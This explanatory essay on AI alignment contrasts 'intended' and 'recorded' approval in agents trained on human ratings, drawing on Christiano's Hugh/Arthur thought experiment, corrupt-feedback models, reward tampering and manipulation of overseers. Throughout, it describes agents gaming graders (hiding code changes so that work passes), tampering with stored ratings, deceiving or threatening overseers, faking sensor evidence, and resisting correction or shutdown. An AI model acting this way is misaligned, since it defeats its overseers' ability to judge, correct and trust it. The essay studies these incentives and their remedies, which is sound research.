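# Two concepts of approval: what an agent learns when it could interfere with its own evaluation

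## How an agent is trained on human approval

Training on human approval shapes an AI system by trial and error. The system does something, a person (or a program standing in for the person) scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can define, such as summarising a report or giving tactful advice.

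A system trained on human approval may learn to seek either the score a person would give if left alone (*intended approval*) or whatever score ends up in the record, however it got there (*recorded approval*). These scores are usually the same, but they differ when the system interferes with its own evaluation, for example by misleading the person, hiding evidence or altering the stored score. Similar cases have already occurred with automated scoring. Anthropic (2026) reported that in some training exercises its Claude models hid code changes from the system that graded their work, so that the work would pass.

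### Agents, actions and ratings

In machine learning, an *agent* is anything that observes a situation and picks an action, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick. In reinforcement learning, actions earn a number called the *reward*, and training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of the room, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone earn more reward, and the policy settles into something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

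The thermostat's reward is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for a good reply to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgments. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use those preferences to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers. Finally, the language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this setup, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer.

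A reward model is one kind of *grader*, which is any human or automated process that scores a model's output. The *overseer* is the person, perhaps with AI helpers, whose judgement should guide the agent. An overseer has reasons for a judgement, but the training algorithm receives only a number, with no record of how it was produced.

### Why a set of ratings fits more than one rule

According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, was trained using 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. That took a lot of human labour, but it is still a tiny sample of what people might ask. Many different rules fit any finite list of scored cases, and those rules can disagree about every case not on the list.

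If the thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer on the wall, "keep the room near 70" and "keep the thermometer near 70" earn the same reward as long as the thermometer is accurate. But if the agent has a hair dryer, it can meet the second goal without the first by heating the thermometer while the room stays cold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always sat in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that spot had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. This is usually called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It can happen even when every score is correct, as in the coin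 game. In other cases the ratings themselves are at fault. The same report describes an experiment in which AI systems trained with feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but were right no more often than before, because the scores rewarded the wrong thing.

The point holds well beyond games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general lemma that training in an environment that does not distinguish between goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. Ambiguity alone does not determine which goal the agent learns, though the result may not be random. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and presents a method for predicting their behaviour there from their training, which fits the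 data well. The agent's goal can matter greatly because, according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, behaviour that looks nearly identical in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it.

### Hugh and Arthur

In 2014 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF, proposed building agents around approval from the start. His essay *Approval directed agents* describes an artificial agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Whenever Arthur acts, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such an agent *approval-directed*.

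Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything, because the ratings are hypothetical. One Hugh can therefore oversee any number of Arthurs. The hypothetical Hugh can also think for far longer than a real supervisor could, with assistants, powerful computers and hindsight. He can look at decisions in much finer detail, too. If Arthur plays chess, Hugh might rate its choices about which lines of play to explore, as well as its moves.

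At the time, most people thinking about advanced AI assumed a goal-directed agent, which does whatever best achieves some outcome. In chess, such an agent plays the moves that win, including moves whose point Hugh would never understand. Arthur instead plays the moves that Hugh would think are good. An action has to look good to both of them, so Arthur's play is limited by the weaker judge. Christiano accepted this drawback for the sake of two advantages.

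One advantage of training on approval is that mistakes should stay mild. Suppose Hugh, the overseer, is feeling apathetic and rates proposals after only a glance. Arthur, the agent, will then act half-heartedly, and Hugh will soon notice. By contrast, a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the problem, because correction would get in the way of that goal. The other advantage is that designers have to settle very little in advance. If they give a goal-directed agent the wrong goal or poor starting assumptions about the world, the agent might never correct the error on its own. Arthur handles an unforeseen situation by doing what Hugh would most approve of, which can include repairing Arthur's own design or consulting a better overseer. People could start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together.

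Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully, because Arthur acts on the rating he expects. In Christiano's example, Arthur puts the chance that a bridge will collapse at 1 per cent, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite the risk. Christiano advised Hugh to approve of a crossing only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe, and to penalise a disastrous crossing heavily but needless caution only slightly. If Hugh deducts just 0.005 for needless caution, for instance, the expected rating for staying put rises to about 0.995 and Arthur waits.

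Other researchers objected to the whole approach, and Christiano answered them in *Learn policies or goals?* They argued that a goal plus a model of the world is often the simplest description of good behaviour, that information about what people want is plentiful while ratings of single decisions take a lot of effort to collect, and that an approval-directed agent can never do better than its overseer's judgement. Christiano replied with a thought experiment in which you are in Arthur's position, working for an alien. You could watch the aliens, work out what they seem to value, and help them get it. That would earn you approval at least as well as any method that learns goals directly, and you would need very few ratings, just enough to confirm guesses such as "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes". To address the limit on judgement, Christiano suggested that Hugh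 could rate Arthur with the help of another approval-directed agent, so that together they are smart enough to judge Arthur's actions.

The alien story is a good answer on cost, but it also means that Arthur mostly infers what "approval" is, and the ratings do little more than confirm those inferences. An agent that knows enough about the world to make them will also know about the keyboards and databases used to record the ratings.

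### Three ways of defining approval

A computer cannot calculate "the rating Hugh would give after long thought", and the real Hugh cannot rate every plan an agent considers. *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post, notes that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year. An agent doing useful work would consider far too many for anyone to inspect, so it needs a learned stand-in for its supervisor. The post leaves open the problem of what happens when the stand-in and the supervisor disagree. Christiano's essay considers three ways of telling Arthur what approval is, depending on what the underlying AI can do.

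**A question in natural language.** The easy case is an imagined system that can assign a probability to any sentence. The designers ask it how Hugh would rate action *a* on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. The program evaluates this question for every action and takes the one with the highest expected answer. The designers can specify a wiser overseer just by rewriting the question. Christiano chose a few hours because very long reflection might alter Hugh's priorities or persuade him that he is living in a simulation, whereas a few hours at a desk under normal conditions should leave him much as he was. The question doesn't mention a stored score, so a system that understood it as people do would be aiming at something close to intended approval.

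**A mathematical definition.** At the opposite extreme, the system handles only perfectly precise statements, of the form "algorithm A returns output *y* on input *x*". It has no concept of Hugh or of Hugh's opinion, so the designers would have to define both as algorithms. Christiano had written such definitions for approval upon reflection. He was "pretty hesitant" about them but found it promising that one could make any progress in such a restricted setting. He expected real systems to fall between these two cases, sharing some human concepts but not others.

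**Labelled examples.** Here the system can only use a list of inputs and their correct outputs to predict the output for a new input. Arthur keeps a model of its sensor readings and the approval each action receives. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted approval and records the next observation. Hugh may at any time enter an approval value for any action at any step, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur then updates its model. Christiano felt less comfortable with this case and would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high.

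His discomfort is understandable, because nobody has told this Arthur what "approval" means. Arthur has a column of numbers and must work out what produces them. Christiano wrote that if Arthur is clever enough, it eventually learns that approval refers to whatever Hugh will later enter. That theory fits the numbers, since Hugh entered all of them. Hugh meant each number to be his considered opinion of an action, and that theory fits equally well. As long as Hugh enters what he thinks and nobody else enters anything, no entry can be evidence for one theory over the other.

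If a stranger enters a 1 for an action that Hugh would have scored 0, the action's recorded approval is 1 and its intended approval is 0. What Arthur does next depends on which of the two it learned to predict. Christiano listed this problem among the pitfalls of learning from examples. Because Arthur acts on predictions, false entries could influence it as soon as it expects them, even before anyone has made them. In the worst case, the resulting change in Arthur's behaviour gives the stranger the opportunity to make them. Christiano nonetheless maintained that Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgements, a claim that rests on how Arthur compares actions as well as on what it predicts.

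Christiano sketched some improvements. Designers could supply other facts about approval besides the sample values, and so move gradually from pure examples towards an explicit definition. More ambitiously, they could make the learning process itself approval-directed, in the hope that it would not acquire "complicated undesired concepts". It is doubtful that recorded approval would count as one, because although it is undesired, "the number in the file" is not very complicated and may well be simpler than "what Hugh would have said if Arthur had left him alone". Examples remained central to his later *Concrete approval-directed agents*, in which a learner trains on an operator's scores for a small share of its actions.

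Current language models learn from examples of both human and automated judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, and mentions crowd workers who select the answers they prefer. Lambert says one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent. Lambert also describes training in which a model scores answers against a written rubric or, for tasks such as mathematics, an automatic check decides whether they are right.

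## Stating the two concepts of approval precisely

Intended approval is the rating the overseer would give an action if the agent had not interfered with the evaluation, and recorded approval is whatever rating ends up in the record. Christiano's Arthur could choose actions using either one. The difference is easier to state exactly with one symbol for the overseer's opinion and another for whatever happens to that opinion before it reaches the agent.

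### The definitions in symbols

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a *Markov decision process*, with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. This model assumes that the reward always reaches the agent intact. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and proposes a "corrupt feedback" version of the model.

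In their version, the agent starts in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, and sends the overseer a query *k*. The overseer's true answer is δ(*s*, *k*). The action moves the world to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives c(*s′*, *k*, δ(*s*, *k*)). The *corruption function* c takes the true answer and returns the one the agent observes. It depends on the new state because the action interferes with the rating by changing something in the world, such as a database or somebody's mood.

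Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, applied this to approval. There the query is itself an action, and δ(*s*, *k*) is how much the overseer approves of action *k* in state *s*. In ordinary training the agent gets a rating for the action it is taking, so *k* = *a*, and the two concepts are:

- intended approval of *a* in *s*: δ(*s*, *a*)
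- recorded approval of *a* in *s*: c(*s′*, *a*, δ(*s*, *a*))

The two concepts coincide exactly where c changes nothing, that is, where c(*s′*, *a*, δ(*s*, *a*)) = δ(*s*, *a*). This has to hold for each outcome, not just on average. If a fault added 1 to half of all ratings and subtracted 1 from the rest, the average would still be correct even though every rating was wrong.

A *disagreement case* is a situation in which the two concepts give an action different scores. Some disagreement cases don't change what the agent does. If a faulty spreadsheet adds 0.1 to every rating, the scores differ everywhere, but the same action is still best under both concepts. Behaviour can change only where c differs between actions.

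Intended approval is also different from a correct rating. If Hugh, the overseer, misreads a good essay and gives it 0.3 without any interference from Arthur, its intended and recorded approval are both 0.3. Kumar and colleagues set a higher standard in their example of a personal assistant. The true reward in that example reflects the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation", and c also covers biases in the information the user has, so Hugh's mistake would count as corruption. The lower standard has the advantage of distinguishing an overseer who judges badly from an agent that tampers with the judgement.

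### An agent with three options

Suppose Arthur can do honest work, idle, or press a button that adds 1 to the recorded rating. Hugh thinks poorly of pressing the button.

| Action | Intended approval (Hugh's rating) | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Idling | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pressing the button | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Uesato and colleagues studied this kind of corruption, in which each state adds a fixed amount to any rating. Here the amount is 0 after working or idling and 1 after pressing the button.

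Suppose that all the ratings so far are for working and idling. Work should score 0.8 and idling 0.2, whether the numbers are Hugh's opinions or simply whatever gets into the record. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to the data. That ratio is 1 for every rating in the first two rows, so no number of these ratings changes the odds. Noise in Hugh's ratings doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, because both predict the same noise. Watching Arthur choose between working and idling doesn't help either, since both concepts would lead it to work.

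Letting Arthur try the button doesn't help Hugh either. Arthur receives 1.05, as recorded approval predicts. He would receive 0.05 only if Hugh rated the button while nobody was pressing it. The formalism allows this because *k* and *a* can differ, and decoupled feedback, a training method from the same work, relies on it.

### Where interference acts

The button changes the stored number. Arthur could also change what Hugh sees, or change Hugh.

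REALab is a simulated 3D world that records each rating physically, as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent can push the blocks around or carry them off. The overseer's program moves one block every time it writes a new rating, so if the agent shifts that block, only the next reading is wrong. The other block is the base. If the agent shifts the base, every later reading is wrong, because the program keeps placing the first block relative to where the base used to be.

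Threats also count as interference with the record. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that coercion leaves the victim's capacity to decide intact and exploits it. A threatened Hugh still thinks the action deserves 0.05, but he types 1.

When an agent interferes with evidence, the overseer reasons well from bad information. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that manages an economy and earns its reward from official statistics. It finds ways to influence the surveys, and reported unemployment falls while real unemployment stays the same. The notation fits this case a little awkwardly, because δ takes the actual state of the world as its input and c acts only on the answer, whereas a misled overseer never forms the true answer. We can still treat c as turning the rating he would have given with accurate evidence into the one he gave.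 In REALab the agent can corrupt the overseer's instruments directly, which is more realistic.

An agent can also interfere with the overseer's judgement. The same paper describes an assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. It argues that lastingly changing someone's preferences is equivalent to altering each answer they give, provided the agent observes the same numbers. The two are equivalent in that respect, but they need quite different remedies.

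Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* divides interference by whether anyone can put it right. An attempt to deceive Hugh is recoverable, because another AI system can rebut it. A threat is unrecoverable, and so is an attack on Hugh's computer that makes him register approval before he has consulted anyone. This cuts across the question of where the interference acts, as some examples show:

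| Where it acts | Recoverable | Unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Arthur changes a score, but a separate log keeps the original | Arthur takes over the machine that registers approval |
| The evidence | Arthur writes a misleading summary of files that Hugh can still open | Arthur deletes the only copy of the files |
| The judgement | Arthur flatters Hugh, and a colleague points it out | Arthur teaches Hugh to distrust every other adviser |

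Anything in the middle column is recoverable only while somebody is checking. If nobody opens the files before the rating goes into training, the misleading summary will affect what the agent learns.

In a simulation, the gap between the concepts is easy to measure, because the program still has the values it wrote to the blocks. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the gap between true and observed feedback ever exceeded 10. But an agent that learned directly from the true rewards, and so had nothing to gain from the blocks, crossed that threshold in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by bumping into them accidentally. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working. The gap is also harder to measure with a human overseer, because nobody has a separate copy of the true rating to compare with the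 record.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

The button is clearly interference, even without a theory of manipulation. Interference with Hugh's judgement is harder to identify, because Arthur can also change Hugh's mind by good means. Suppose Hugh would give a plan 0.3 at first sight, but enters 0.8 after Arthur talks to him for ten minutes. If the talk was honest persuasion, the intended approval is 0.8 and c added nothing. If it was manipulation, the intended approval is 0.3 and c added 0.5. The record contains 0.8 either way. The formalism takes δ and c as given, so it cannot determine which description is right.

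Philosophers disagree about where to draw this line for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into three families. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. That fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, but not nagging or peer pressure, which the target almost always notices. Expanding the definition to all non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it would then include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

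Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does to Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails, partly because nagging and emotional blackmail don't require any trick. The remaining accounts define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which includes nagging but excludes what Iago does. Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, but then it is unclear what makes both of them manipulation.

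Framing is an especially awkward case for an agent that reports to an overseer, because any report, including Arthur's to Hugh, has to put something first. Patients may be more willing to have an operation if the surgeon describes it as having a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent fatality rate. Some philosophers conclude that, because the surgeon has to say one or the other first, choosing between them deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a man on a crowded underground train is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door.

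AI researchers have mostly settled for working definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. So after his ten minutes with Arthur, Hugh can check the claims and see whether he still wants to enter 0.8. But checking that each claim is true is not enough. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

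The paper puts more weight on awareness. If you know that someone is influencing you, the influence is persuasion when you assent and coercion when you don't. Manipulation is then covert influence. But Hugh might know that Arthur is trying to convince him without knowing anything about how Arthur picks its arguments or how its developers trained it. The paper finds no general answer to how much he would need to know.

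Another approach is to wait for the person to complain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, and gives a test for telling distorted values from values that someone has genuinely refined. The test requires explicit evidence that the AI caused the change. Typical signs of distortion are that users later feel "talked into" a moral position, or resent having left the judgement to the AI. The test should raise few false alarms, but it will miss people who never notice that they were manipulated, and fewer people will notice as the manipulation gets better.

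### When to take the rating

The phrase "if the agent had not interfered" could refer to Hugh before the act, Hugh after he has thought it over, or a purely hypothetical Hugh.

If Hugh rates a proposal beforehand and stores the rating safely elsewhere, the button can't alter it. But viewing the proposal could still bias the rating. In the 2015 essay *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano warned that if a system cares about its ratings, its proposals will be optimised so that merely viewing them distorts the overseer's judgement. An early rating also leaves out anything Hugh would have learned honestly later.

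The same essay defines the value of an action as how good the operator would consider it "upon reflection". Christiano argued that judging an action takes far less reflection than judging a whole future. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond and Arthur has to choose between them. With enough reflection, Hugh could find out where the diamond is. But to reward Arthur for choosing well, he only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given what Arthur knows and how long Arthur has to think. So Hugh needs to know everything Arthur knows, but nothing more.

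Even that may be hard to achieve, because Hugh would probably need help from AI assistants, which would then have their own chance to interfere. Christiano acknowledged that defining "reflection" is a tricky philosophical problem, and expected that in practice it would mean people working with existing AI systems for something like a week.

A delay might at least let the agent's influence wear off, but the evidence is mixed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who used a language model as a thinking partner shifted their value priorities towards personal concerns, although the model neither named any values nor argued for anything. The shift had receded by the next task, so a short break before the rating would have removed most of it. But in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots steered people towards stricter or more lenient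 moral judgements, and those shifts persisted for 14 days. If Arthur had deliberately tried to change Hugh's values, a two-week delay might not be enough.

That leaves the hypothetical Hugh, with whom Arthur never interfered. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this idea precise. They write θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. They compare the probabilities of the ways θ could develop when the AI system follows its policy with the probabilities if the system always did nothing. If these differ at all, the system has influenced the person.

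This definition of influence is clear, but it doesn't separate legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. A good mathematics tutor must influence pupils in this sense to be useful. The definition also requires someone to decide what "doing nothing" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that, for a system that recommends social media posts, it could mean random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommendations, or no platform at all.

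### An overseer whom the agent has shaped

The hypothetical becomes stranger the longer Arthur and Hugh work together. After ten years, a Hugh who had never dealt with Arthur would be practically another person, and it isn't obvious that his opinion of today's plan should count for more than the actual Hugh's.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues explore this with the example of Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposures at +100. If the system follows the original Bob's ratings, its behavior depends on what he was like when the designers collected his preferences. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system should keep him one, and bring him back if he starts to recover. Using the final Bob's ratings is worse, because any change that leaves him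 pleased with the result would be approved.

Using the preferences Bob would have developed without the system avoids some of this, but it means the system no longer helps him improve on those preferences. It can also go wrong when a person's preferences wouldn't have changed on their own. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so a system that fulfils his present ambition would make him miserable.

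The paper compares eight such rules and finds that each either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

The case of Diana shows why a better formula is unlikely to be found. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energetic she will want nudges, even for the times when she is tired. In the model, her case has the same states, actions and numbers as Bob's. Yet many people would side with the original Bob, who wants to be left alone, and with the energetic Diana, who is glad she was nudged. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least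 one of them wrong.

On this view, saying where interference begins requires a value judgement. One could object that the model is too sparse because it omits that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is healthy. The paper accepts that its argument depends partly on such omissions, but somebody would still have to decide which facts to add and how much they matter.

The opposing view is that a practical baseline is enough. People help friends whose wishes change without any theory of whose wishes count, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could make similarly acceptable trade-offs. For training, a baseline can be a procedure. The developer fixes the wording of the question, the evidence Hugh receives, the people he may consult, how long he has, and how much he may talk to Arthur first. The rating Hugh gives under these conditions is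 the intended approval. Christiano's question about how Hugh would rate an action after a few hours at his desk was already a baseline of this sort.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment*, from decades of research on decisions, that asking people about their preferences is itself an intervention. The preferences that people express depend on whether the researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If so, Hugh has no rating that is independent of how he is asked, even if Arthur never influences him. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what influence they would welcome, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. They add that this still requires value judgements, because it may be wrong to respect some of the answers.

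So the practical view also needs value judgements. It adds the claim that somebody can make them in advance for a particular job and then train the agent. This seems right for an agent that writes code and has Hugh score it once a day, because most of the worrying interference there involves altered scores and hidden evidence, which any reasonable baseline rules out. The claim seems much less plausible for a tutor or a companion, whose purpose is to change the person who rates it. One procedure would have to protect Bob and still get Diana off the sofa, and its developers would have to decide which changes in people they wanted before they could say what intended approval was.

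## Working out which concept rewards forcing a high score

Arthur can work, idle or press the button. If Arthur seeks intended approval, it works, because Hugh rates working highest, at 0.80. If Arthur seeks recorded approval, it presses the button, because that puts 1.05 in the record. Hugh's opinions and Arthur's knowledge of the button are the same in both cases.

### When interference pays

Call the best honest action *a* and the interfering action *b*, and suppose that honest work leaves the rating intact. An Arthur that seeks recorded approval prefers to interfere when

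c(*s′*, *b*, δ(*s*, *b*)) > δ(*s*, *a*)

or, if it is unsure what will happen, when the expected value of the left side is larger. The button adds a fixed amount, so pressing it pays whenever that amount exceeds 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, the difference between Hugh's opinions of working and of pressing.

An Arthur that seeks intended approval prefers to interfere only when δ(*s*, *b*) > δ(*s*, *a*). The corruption function c does not appear in this condition, so it doesn't matter how much the button adds. Arthur would still press the button if Hugh favoured pressing it, for instance because Hugh had asked for a test.

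Punishment changes the numbers in the calculation for recorded approval, but not its form. Suppose the button works with probability *q*, and otherwise Hugh catches Arthur and enters his honest score of 0.05. Pressing the button then gives Arthur a higher expected score than not pressing it if *q* is above 0.75. If Hugh instead enters −10 whenever he catches Arthur, *q* has to exceed about 0.98. This punishment deters a clumsy agent, but not one that has become good at avoiding detection.

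Lasting interference can benefit an agent even when it adds very little to each rating. If one press raised every rating from then on by 0.01, an agent that maximised its total over *n* ratings would lose 0.75 once and gain 0.01*n*, so pressing would increase its total if *n* were greater than 75. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers the extreme case of an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards for all time. Such an agent also has reason to stop people from switching it off or ending the tampering. Even before it tampers, the possibility of doing so later gives it reason to protect itself and deceive people, and it might earn its reward honestly until then only to avoid suspicion. A simpler agent might just associate high rewards with actions that satisfy people, and whether trained models represent reward at all is a separate question.

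### Following causes from the action to the objective

Developers rarely know the numbers in these sums. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a test that needs only a diagram of what affects what. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, the rewards it tries to maximise and everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. In the paper's terms, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an outcome if it can do so and the outcome raises the reward it observes. Influencing something can therefore be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

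Recorded approval is defined to depend on the new state *s′*, so a path runs from Arthur's action through *s′* to the objective. That state includes the database, Hugh's files and Hugh's mood. The definition of intended approval gives no such path, so under it Arthur gains nothing by changing any of those things.

This reasoning covers one action at a time. Hugh's opinion on Tuesday depends on the state of the world that day, including whatever Arthur did to him on Monday. If Arthur maximised its total approval over the week, it could raise Tuesday's rating by influencing Hugh on Monday, even if nobody ever touched the record. Designers could prevent this by defining intended approval in terms of a Hugh whom Arthur has never influenced. Or they could have Arthur choose each action only for that action's own rating, as Christiano proposed.

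*MONA* (2025) proves a theorem that makes the second remedy precise. MONA is a training method that rewards an agent one step at a time, using an overseer's judgement of where the step will lead. A MONA agent choosing an action can have an incentive to control the resulting state and that step's reward and approval, but it has no incentive to control later states and rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have an incentive to control those too.

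The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to press a button that works immediately, or to trick Hugh if it can do so in one step. David Lindner, one of the method's developers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the feedback doesn't reward plans that people don't understand, including potential reward hacking plans. That helps only as far as Hugh can tell whether he really understands a plan.

The path test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, but the actual effect may be zero. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum everywhere has no reason to edit it, even if the diagram contains a path from editing to reward. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one thing can't affect another. A designer who leaves out the arrow from Arthur's messages to Hugh's mood will find no incentive for Arthur to flatter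 Hugh, even if one exists.

### Scoring plans with the present evaluator

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for each rock and each diamond there. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the settings initially reward rocks and penalize diamonds. Stepping on a setting's tile flips that setting, and stepping on the user's tile corrects both. The designers hope the agent will step on the user's tile, get the correction and collect diamonds.

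| In the goal area | Score with the initial settings (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Score with the user's settings (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | Score with both settings at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best plan for a standard reinforcement learning agent is to make both settings +1 and then collect everything. An agent that does this tampers with its own reward function, much as Arthur would by pressing the button.

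One remedy is *current reward function optimisation*, in which the agent scores each future it imagines with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function. An agent planning at time *k* maximises the sum of R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₖ*) over future times *t*, where S*ₜ* is the state at time *t* and Θ*ₖ* is the setting at time *k*. The standard agent instead uses Θ*ₜ*, the setting at the later time, which its actions can change. With the initial settings, "flip the diamond setting and collect one of each" scores 0 and "collect one rock" scores 1, so the agent no longer gains by flipping the setting. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

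Even with the remedy, how the agent treats correction depends on how it predicts its own future behaviour. If it foresees that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds, which count as −1 by its present settings, it walks around the user to protect the wrong settings and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always choose by its present settings, it has no reason to avoid the user. It sets off to get rocks, crosses the user's tile, has its settings corrected there, and collects diamonds as intended.

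Scoring plans with the present evaluator removes the reason to inflate the score, but can leave the agent with a reason to keep the evaluator from changing. If Arthur planned far ahead and valued whatever today's Hugh wants, it might likewise hide news that would change Hugh's mind. But Hugh differs from the settings in the grid because he has opinions about what Arthur does to him, and can give a low rating to a plan for keeping him ignorant if he recognises it as one. The settings only count rocks and diamonds, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward function doesn't score changes to itself.

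Another assumption is that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or systems could read the settings, the agent might edit them to persuade those readers that it would cooperate.

Another design in the same paper comes closer to the definition of intended approval. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that an agent that learns its reward function from a person can manipulate that person to change what it learns. To prevent this, the agent can maximise the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have set diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1, so it collects diamonds.

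Such an agent has no reason to change what the user teaches it, but it can still have a reason to find out more. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user. It might also ignore a genuine correction that the user would never have made in the imagined world.

None of this protects the evidence. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens and then walk to the goal area. The reward function is intact and scores the false picture as its designers wrote it to. To fix this, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 scoring what the agent believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. An agent that put the pictures there can know that there are no diamonds behind them. But the evaluator has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can do well by having beliefs that the evaluator misreads. Hugh would also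 need to read Arthur's beliefs, which may involve concepts Hugh has never encountered.

### Putting Hugh in the evaluator's place

*Wireheading* means getting reward by taking control of whatever produces it. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept pressing a lever for stimulation and neglected to eat. *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics*, by Steven Byrnes, explains a distinction that Abram Demski drew in 2018. In the *easy problem of wireheading*, as Demski called it, an agent edits its own utility function to give a high output. The solution is for the agent to evaluate plans with its current function, as in the grid.

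In the *hard problem of wireheading*, the agent maximises a person's evaluation, so it deceives or manipulates the person. Demski suggested that approval-directed agents solve this in the same way, by having the person evaluate plans as they are now. Hugh might be delighted with a plan to brainwash him after it had been carried out, but he gives it a low score now.

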